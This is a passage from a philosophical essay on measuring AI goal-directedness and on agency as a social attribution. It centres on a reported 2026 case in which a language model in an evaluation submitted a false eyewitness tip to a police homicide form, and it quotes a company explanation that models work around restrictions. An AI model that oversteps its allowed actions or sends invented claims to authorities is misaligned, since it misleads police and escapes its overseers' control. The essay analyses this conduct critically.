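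The same problem affects people. Someone who goes to the kitchen for cheese may never have considered whether cream cheese would do, and there may be no fact about it. Nobody concludes that the person went to the kitchen for no reason. Rajcic and Søgaard's objection is therefore strong against the idea that a measurement can reveal a system's one exact goal, but weaker against comparisons, such as the finding that a mouse's turns depend on where the food is and not on which corridor is brighter.

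### Two mice

Rajcic and Søgaard then put a second mouse in the maze. Each mouse can smell the cheese and watch the other, and they move at the same time. If they are competing, the best move for each depends on what the other does. Suppose one mouse sees the other walk away from the cheese. The mouse walking away may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be trying to lure its rival in the wrong direction. If it is bluffing, it is walking away in order to get the cheese, but each step would lower its score on a simple measure of goal-directedness.

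MacDermott and colleagues' measure uses diagrams in which causes never run in a circle, so it can't represent two mice whose choices depend on each other in this way. Game theory can represent them by looking for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither mouse could do better by changing only its own. But the number of strategies to check grows exponentially, and the modeller has to assume how much each mouse knows about the other and how many steps ahead it reasons.

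Part of this problem comes from a fault in the formula, which a formula built on game theory could fix. The rest is mostly that the calculation is difficult. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that when something is hard to measure in a given model, the model may be inadequate and the thing may still exist. An inadequate model is a good reason to distrust a score for an AI agent that bargains with people and other agents, but it doesn't show that there is no fact about whether the mouse was bluffing.

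### Looking for goals inside the system

Rajcic and Søgaard tested whether finding the goal inside the system could avoid all these difficulties. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than guessing. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks can pursue the same goal in so many different ways that the goal leaves no recognisable trace.

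The experiment doesn't support such a broad conclusion. Two networks can do the same job with different weights, so comparing the weights of separately trained networks is an especially hard way to look for a shared goal. Rajcic and Søgaard concede that the program they used may have been unsuited to the task. Arghal and colleagues examined the activity of a single network while it worked and could read off roughly where it represented the goal.

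In a second, more persuasive argument, a mouse has learned to look for something yellow, and the cheese is the only yellow thing in its maze. Nothing inside the mouse represents cheese as such. What it is looking for depends partly on its surroundings, so examining its brain alone would not reveal that its searches lead to cheese.

### A goal for everything

The measures so far start with a goal and test how well it fits a system. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) ask which systems have any goal and beliefs that fit them perfectly. They describe a system by how it responds to every possible series of inputs, then pair it with an imaginary environment that includes a signal for success and doesn't have to resemble the real environment. They assume that the system wants to maximise its chance of succeeding at least once. If nothing could do better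 in the imaginary environment than the system does, an observer may say that the system behaves as if it believed it was there and wanted to succeed.

They find that every system has at least one description of this kind. For some systems, the description is trivial. For example, a mouse that tosses a coin at each junction acts optimally in an imaginary maze where every choice leads to success, but any other mouse would also act optimally there.

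Systems that behave without randomness also have a description that fits only them. For example, one can say the steel toy believes that if it ever moves differently from the way it does, it will never be able to succeed. Given that belief, its actual behaviour is the only rational behaviour. The coin-tossing mouse can't have such a description, because its behaviour is a mixture of turning left and turning right. The mixture could be optimal only if both turns were equally good, and then a mouse that always turned left would do just as well.

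McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'". At least for systems without randomness, no feature of behaviour can be explained only by goals and beliefs, so observers can't use such a feature to recognise agents. Some descriptions are still more informative than others. To write down the toy's supposed belief, an observer must already know what the toy will do in every situation, so the belief can't help to predict anything. "The mouse wants the cheese" is only a few words long, yet it lets an observer predict the mouse's turns in mazes that nobody has built yet. McGregor and colleagues accept that their framework doesn't determine which descriptions are better. They suspect the answer has to do with the limits on what real systems can remember and work out.

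The theorem is also compatible with some systems' low scores on MacDermott and colleagues' measure. McGregor and colleagues let the observer invent both the goal and the environment. MacDermott and colleagues hold the environment fixed and can leave the system's own actions out of the possible goals, which prevents the observer from describing the system as believing that it must act exactly as it does. A toy that always turns left can therefore be described perfectly in the first framework, but it scores 0 for seeking cheese in the second.

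An attributed belief must also change in a sensible way as a system learns, but McGregor and colleagues found that the beliefs that best explain a system's behaviour can differ from the ones that the evidence supports. Suppose that a mouse's first move has a 90% chance of succeeding. The mouse ends up in room X if it succeeds and in room Y if it fails, but the rooms look alike, so it can't tell whether it has succeeded. Pressing lever A would bring a second success in X, and pressing lever B would bring a first success in Y. Only the first success counts, so the mouse should press B. An observer with the same information would be 90% sure that the mouse was in X, but to make sense of what the mouse does, the observer has to treat it as if it believed it was in Y.

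### A stricter test

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, set a stricter test that covers a system's internal states as well as its behaviour. A POMDP is a decision problem in which the decision-maker can't see the full state of the world. The observer must assign a belief to each internal state. Whenever the system receives an input, it must move to a state whose belief matches the previous belief updated by Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. Its output must also be the best one given that belief and the goal.

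For example, suppose a mouse's nose is right 80% of the time and the mouse starts with no idea which side the cheese is on. If it smells cheese on the left, it should become 80% sure that the cheese is there. If it smells cheese on the left again, it should become 0.64/0.68, or about 94%, sure. Suppose an observer says that state A of its brain means "50%" and state B means "80%". If the second smell leaves the mouse in state B, this interpretation fails, because the same state can't mean both 80% and 94%. An observer who saw only that the mouse turned left both times would not notice the problem.

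The beliefs must be consistent, but they don't have to be correct. A mouse with the wrong map can pass if it reasons properly from that map. Biehl and Virgo ask whether what happens inside a system could amount to forming beliefs and acting on them, and they contrast this with comparing how well different stances predict its behaviour. They also show that some device passes, by building an abstract machine from the known solution to a decision problem.

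The test is too strict for real animals because it demands exact use of Bayes' theorem. A mouse that only roughly follows the theorem would fail, even if it got the cheese nearly every time. The test is also still too lenient, because one could interpret a thermostat as living in an imaginary world that always matches the thermostat's internal state and rewards whatever output it gives in that state. Its beliefs would then always be consistent and its actions always optimal. McGregor and colleagues describe the conditions in an earlier version of the test, which covered beliefs but not goals, as relatively weak. The test can rule out a particular interpretation of a system, but an interpretation can pass without being worth using.

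### What the scores measure

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness indicates only how well a formal model fits the system it models. This fairly describes what MacDermott and colleagues calculate. Their score depends on the behaviour, the goal and the environment, and a small change to the system can change the score a great deal. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two nearly identical programs can get very different scores if their first moves differ, because those moves may lead to different parts of the maze.

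But the score is relative only in the way that Abel and colleagues say agency is. Two researchers who use the same goal, maze and record of turns will calculate the same score. A researcher who wants to know whether a program is trying to get passwords can specify that goal, and the score may be useful even if the program would score differently on every other goal.

Everitt and colleagues go further and suggest that goal-directedness is a property of the models themselves. As evidence, they report that the models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, and in a similar order when the researchers measured how persistently each model rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. If the scores reflected only the researchers' choices, there would be little reason to expect such consistency. However, all the tasks used the same simulated blocks, and the researchers say that firmly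 establishing the property would take hundreds of tasks in many different settings.

Even a stable property of this kind would not be meaningful agency, because none of these calculations depends on whether failure matters to the system. The mouse and the steel toy both score 0.69 if they reach the cheese every time. If someone shut them both out of the maze for two weeks, the mouse would starve, but the toy would roll to the magnet afterwards as well as before.

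## An AI system's false police tip and agency as a social judgement

The scores researchers calculate for a mouse or a program don't depend on how anyone treats it. Outside the laboratory, people rarely have such scores. When a machine does something unwelcome, they have to decide how to describe what it did and whom to complain to. Some anthropologists and sociologists think that agency comes from such judgements. In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic, the Philadelphia police and several reporters had to make them about a false police tip from an AI system.

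### The tip

Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller language models, had to invent example tasks for randomly selected real web pages and then perform them. On 18 July 2026 the model reached PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved killings, and filled in the tip form for one of the cases. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), it wrote "I recall seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), relaying Anthropic's account, reports that the page contained no such description.

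Anthropic's instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving out personal data or sending anything destructive. According to ABC News, they didn't tell it to avoid forms. The tip was marked as spam, and nobody forwarded it to homicide investigators. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October.

The software agent that repaired a booking program got its goal from a user. In the police tip case, the engineers asked the model to come up with the task itself, and the model generated the idea of sending a tip. The goal was therefore the model's own in a weak sense, but not in the enactivists' sense, because the model's existence didn't depend on whether the tip arrived and there is no evidence that it would have minded either way.

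### Who acted and who had to put it right

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) names the model as the one that acted. It sorts the incidents into four groups and begins the description of each with "Claude". One group covers cases where Claude submitted a sensitive form "when it should not have". That phrase could describe a person who broke a rule or a smoke alarm set off by toast. The word "unintended" in the title refers to the company's intentions and leaves open whether the model had any.

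The company also gave an explanation based on character. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes it as attributing most of the incidents to "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it can't complete a task. This doesn't fit the tip very well, because the instructions hadn't ruled out submitting forms, so there was apparently no restriction to work around.

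The police, by contrast, described AI systems as submitting the information but said technology companies must "prevent their systems from submitting false information to law enforcement". In their statement, they told Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", but they asked nothing of the model.

Reporters used a wider range of verbs. The headline of Sinkewicz (2026), *Anthropic's Claude AI fabricates eyewitness account, submits false murder tip*, has the model both inventing the story and sending it. The summary of Rosenberg's *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) has the model posing as someone who knew about the case. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) uses the more reserved phrase "generated by" a model, which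 could equally describe a weather forecast. The headline of Wilson (2026), *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder*, makes the tip the subject and attributes no action to the model or the company.

"Fabricates" is the strongest of these words, since someone who fabricates a story knows that it is untrue. The text of the tip is weak evidence that the model knew this. "Matching the description" is a stock phrase that a model trained on a great deal of human writing might produce simply because people write such things to the police, though a careless liar might produce it too. An experimenter could learn more by changing what the form leads to, as Kenton and colleagues do with the mouse's maze. If the model left the form blank whenever the page explained that a detective would follow up every tip, the consequences for the police would be part of what guided its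 behaviour. If it filled in real police forms and obvious practice forms in the same way, "fabricates" would probably credit it with too much.

We also can't infer much about what reporters believe from their choice of verb. Newspapers report that a storm killed three people without implying that the storm intended to. But several of the accounts treat the model as the one that sent the tip, and the police still sent their demands to the company.

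### Agency as something people grant

In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) treat the way people talk about such systems as the thing to study. They examine what AI researchers have written about agency since the mid-1990s and object to an assumption they find throughout, that agency is a property of an individual system. In their view, agency is an attribution that one subject makes to another, openly or tacitly, and it can vary with the observer and the legal or technical setting.

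Timaite and Castelle draw on the linguistic anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote in 2001 that "agency is not a quantity that can be measured". She thought it unhelpful to speak of people having more agency, less or none, and wanted researchers to study how agency is "socioculturally mediated" at particular times and places. If she is right, the scores for mice and language models measure something else, and accounts that let agency vary by degree, such as Chai and Railton's, also describe something else. Timaite and Castelle guess that AI researchers find degrees natural because they train models by reducing a single number, the error, and so routinely turn qualities into quantities.

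The objection is stronger against the word "agency" than against the measurements. We can measure how often a mouse turns towards the cheese and what share of freelance projects a software agent completes, and both could rise even if nobody ever used the word. Ahearn could accept this and still deny that either number measures how much agency there is. Her position also differs somewhat from the one that Timaite and Castelle build on it. She defines agency, as cited by Vorhölter, as a socioculturally mediated capacity to act. A society can shape a capacity, by schooling it or forbidding its use, without creating it by attributing it.

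Some of the best evidence about attribution comes from grammar. English treats "the boy" the same way in "the boy threw the rock" and "the boy fell". Languages with ergative marking add a marker to "the boy" in the first sentence but not in the second. Samoan is one such language, and Timaite and Castelle cite Alessandro Duranti's work on it as showing that the marking can reveal whom a speaker regards as an agent. An anthropologist can therefore record who uses the marker, for whom, and on what occasions. English makes it easy to avoid saying who the agent is, with passive constructions or with a headline in which a tip goes to a spam folder.

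Ahearn's approach describes how people mark agents. The sociologist Fabian Anicker and two colleagues (2024) set aside what agency "really" is and ask how people tell agents from non-agents, and "under which conditions" they begin treating AI systems as agents. They call this the social licensing of agency. To license something is to treat it as an agent that can be held accountable for what it does, which goes well beyond calling it "he", as one of Heider and Simmel's viewers called the large triangle.

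Timaite and Castelle think companies have a reason to seek such a licence for their products. If the public sees a model as the one that acts, blame for failures may fall on an opaque neural network instead of on the people who built and sold it. They take part of this worry from the sociologist Monica Casper, who argued in 1994 that attributing agency to things can deflect attention from human power and accountability. Casper had in mind scholars influenced by Bruno Latour, who counted anything that makes a difference as an actor, including a hammer or a door closer. Latour's sense of the word is close to the broad one in which detergent acts on a stain, and it gives no way to tell whom to hold to account.

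### What people attribute to chatbots

If agency depends on attribution, it matters how much people agree about who is an agent. Anicker and Flaßhoff tested this in 2024 by having people interact with chatbots based on large language models and then fill in a questionnaire. Timaite and Castelle report that some participants saw the chatbots as agents and others did not. Timaite and Castelle take this as a sign that people can disagree about who is an agent even when they share a language and a culture.

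This result is awkward for the attribution view. If each person's attribution makes an agent, the same software can be an agent for one participant and not for the next, and neither can learn anything about it from the other's judgement. One could accept this and say only that something is an agent for a particular person. Otherwise, the attribution that counts has to be a community's, and the community in this case hadn't reached a view. People also answer a questionnaire afterwards, and their answers may not match how they behaved. Someone who argued with a chatbot for ten minutes, as they would with a person, may still tick "just a program".

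Larger surveys have mostly asked about feelings and consciousness, which people attribute to machines more reluctantly than planning. For *Folk Psychological Attributions of Consciousness to Large Language Models* (2024), Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 US residents about ChatGPT, and 67% thought there was at least some possibility that it had experiences. The more often people used ChatGPT, the more they attributed to it. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2025), by Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, reports 3,500 responses to a nationally representative survey of American adults in 2021 and 2023. In 2023, one in five believed that some AI system was already sentient, and 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI.

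The gap between 67% and one in five arises at least partly because the surveys asked different questions, and it is much easier to allow a possibility than to assert a fact. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 838 members of the US public and 582 AI researchers for probabilities. The median member of the public gave a 5% chance that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by 2024, and the median researcher gave 1%. For 2034, the medians were 30% and 25%. Anyone who wants to base a chatbot's status on what people attribute to it therefore has to say which question people should have answered. None of these surveys asked whether a chatbot can act.

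De Santis and Rizzi (2025), in *Noosemia*, propose that people attribute intentions and an inner life to chatbots because the answers are fluent and apt, and users can't reconstruct how the chatbot arrived at them. Viewers of Heider and Simmel's film attributed motives to the triangles because of how they moved, whereas chatbot users do so because of what the chatbot writes. De Santis and Rizzi compare the user to someone who is enchanted by a conjuror despite knowing that there is a trick. People reacted similarly to ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by matching patterns in what the user typed, though its replies were far simpler.

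Their account is a proposal based partly on their own experiences with chatbots, and they didn't set out to test or measure anything. They say that the user's attribution doesn't show that the system has consciousness or intentions. They call the fading of the impression of a mind "a-noosemia". A user who has gone through this usually thinks the first impression was wrong, rather than that the chatbot had a mind and lost it.

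### Lightning

The strongest form of the attribution view, that treating something as an agent makes it one, can't explain how people could be wrong about what is an agent. Suppose a village believes that lightning punishes oath-breakers. The villagers plead with it, make it offerings and blame it when a barn burns down. On this view, lightning is an agent in that village, and it stops being one when the villagers' grandchildren learn about electric charge, although the storms have not changed.

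The villagers would reject this account of what they believe. They think lightning would punish oath-breakers even if nobody noticed or regarded it as a punisher. They are mistaken, because lightning is more likely to strike a tall tree beside an honest household than a liar's hut in a hollow. A defender of the attribution view can say that the villagers are wrong about what lightning does but right that it is an agent among them. But this separates two beliefs that the villagers connect, since they regard lightning as an agent because they think it picks out the guilty.

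Ergative marking leads to the same difficulty, because speakers can use it to attribute agency wrongly. A speaker who marks the boy as the agent has said that the boy threw the rock. If the rock rolled off a wall, that statement is false, even if the whole village sincerely repeats it.

Failing to recognise an agent can be worse. Doctors might think a patient with total locked-in syndrome is unconscious, then later find a way to communicate with them. On the strongest form of the view that agency is a social judgement, the patient would have become an agent only when the doctors changed their minds, even though the patient had been trying to get their attention for months.

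Anicker's group can avoid these objections because studying how people identify agents doesn't require assuming that people can't be wrong. Similarly, a historian can study how a church decides who is a saint without deciding whether the miracles happened. Timaite and Castelle can't avoid the objections as easily. They say that agency is inherently relational and call agency as a property of individuals "fictitious and/or ill-defined", so their claim is about what agency is as well as how to study it.

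This weakens Timaite and Castelle's own complaint that companies mislead the public by advertising models as agents. If public attribution were enough to make a model an agent, a company that persuaded the public would have made its claim true, and the advertising would not be misleading. Timaite and Castelle could reply that the attribution is bad because it lets companies escape blame, not because it is false. That reply is consistent, but it assumes that the blame belongs with the company in the first place. The reasons for thinking so are facts about who built the system, who set it to work and who could have stopped it, and those facts don't depend on what the public says.

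### Licences and the abilities behind them

A better defence relies on the word "licence". A medical board licenses doctors according to set standards, and it can refuse or withdraw a licence. Someone doesn't become a doctor because a few patients take them for one. If agency is licensed in a similar way, a single user's impression of a chatbot doesn't settle whether it is an agent, and even a whole village can misjudge by its own standards. The villagers treat lightning as they treat beings who can be moved by pleas and offerings. Lightning strikes as often after an offering as before, so by that standard they should never have licensed it as an agent.

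The defence works, but it changes the attribution view. A medical board's standards concern abilities such as recognising appendicitis. If someone gets a licence with a forged degree but lacks the skill, the board will say it made a mistake. The attribution view must now distinguish the status a community grants from the abilities that status is meant to follow, and the community has the final say only over the status.

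Communities don't always match the status of agent to the abilities of an agent. Under the old English common law, a married woman generally couldn't make a contract in her own name. Married women could plainly understand and keep a bargain, and reformers attacked the rule on those grounds. The reformers thought wives were already agents and that the law was wrong not to recognise them. If agency were only legal and social recognition, they would have been asking for wives to be made into agents. Communities can also grant some of the status without the abilities. Admiralty courts let a creditor sue a ship, though nobody thinks the ship intended to run up the debt. Lawyers treat it as a defendant because it is valuable and can be seized in port, while its owner may be on another continent.

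So the standards sometimes reflect real capacities and sometimes reflect convenience or prejudice. People can investigate which is true in a particular case, but only if they define the capacities independently of the standards. Ahearn's approach remains useful here because it draws attention to who grants the status and who benefits from it, which can't be learned from a score for goal-directedness.

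The Philadelphia tip form is meant for people who know something about a killing, and the tip claimed to come from an eyewitness. An eyewitness has to have been there at the time and seen what happened. The model has no body that could have been there, so the sentence beginning "I recall seeing" was false whoever the killer was. The lack of a body therefore shows that the model was not a witness, although it doesn't settle most disputes about software agents. It also leaves open whether the model acted, because sending a form requires only a connection to the website, and the tip did arrive.

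Witnesses also have to be available afterwards. The model invited the police to make contact, but the copy that wrote the tip had presumably stopped running soon after, so a detective who called back would have needed to reach a person at Anthropic.

### Acting and answering

Holding someone to account usually involves asking them for an explanation, expecting them to put things right, and sometimes punishing them. An agent in the goal-directed sense needn't be able to respond to any of this. If a dog bites a postman, the dog acted, but the postman seeks compensation from the owner. Young children can likewise choose to throw something long before they are old enough for anyone to sue them. Whether something acted is a separate question from whether it can answer for what it did, and much of the argument about AI agents comes from assuming that anything that acts can also answer for its actions.

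Only people answered for the false police tip. Anthropic's staff investigated, notified the police, briefed the White House about the cases that involved government agencies, and met Philadelphia police officials. The company switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour, and said it was changing how it trains its models. Retraining is closer to repairing a machine than to making the model answer for the tip, since the model neither accepts the criticism nor decides to do better, and the company could apply the same change to a model that had never sent a tip.

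A company can answer in this way because it has spokespeople, money and procedures that outlast any one employee. A software agent may be able to send a form without help, but it has no means of making amends.

The case therefore gives only partial support to Timaite and Castelle's worry about blame. Anthropic, the police and most reporters said that the model had submitted the tip, but the police still held the company answerable, in rather sharp terms. However, the conditions for holding it answerable were unusually favourable, because the company disclosed the incident itself, nobody was hurt, and only one company was involved. "The agent did it" might be a more effective excuse when a business runs another company's model inside a third company's software and none of them is keen to come forward.

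Even in the Philadelphia case, the choice of grammatical subject affected what readers would notice. One true account is that Claude submitted a sensitive form when it should not have. Another is that Anthropic let a model act on randomly chosen live websites, didn't forbid it to submit forms, and took ten weeks to find out what it had sent. The first naturally raises questions about the model's character, such as whether it is too persistent, and the second about who wrote the instructions and who was checking the results. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, took the second approach in a letter to Anthropic about other incidents that summer, asking whether anyone had noticed unusual network traffic and "who, if anyone, was responsible" for reviewing the logs.

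Refusing to say that the model acted also has a drawback. Lucy Suchman and Jutta Weber, writing about autonomous weapons in 2016, reject the idea that autonomy is intrinsic to a machine and treat it as an effect of how people talk and how they connect humans with machines. Their view helps keep attention on commanders and manufacturers. But engineers who want to prevent another false tip need to know that no person chose to send this one, and that a model told to invent its own tasks may invent one that involves the police. Calling the model an agent, in the minimal sense of something that pursues goals, conveys this quickly. It would be odd to give up a useful description because some readers might blame the wrong party, since a writer can explain who is responsible.

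Timaite and Castelle think their view could support regulation that licenses AI agents. A regulator would need to find out what a system does with a form, such as one for police tips, when nobody has told it not to use it. Public opinion can't answer that question. The regulator would also need to know how to contact someone who can be held financially liable.
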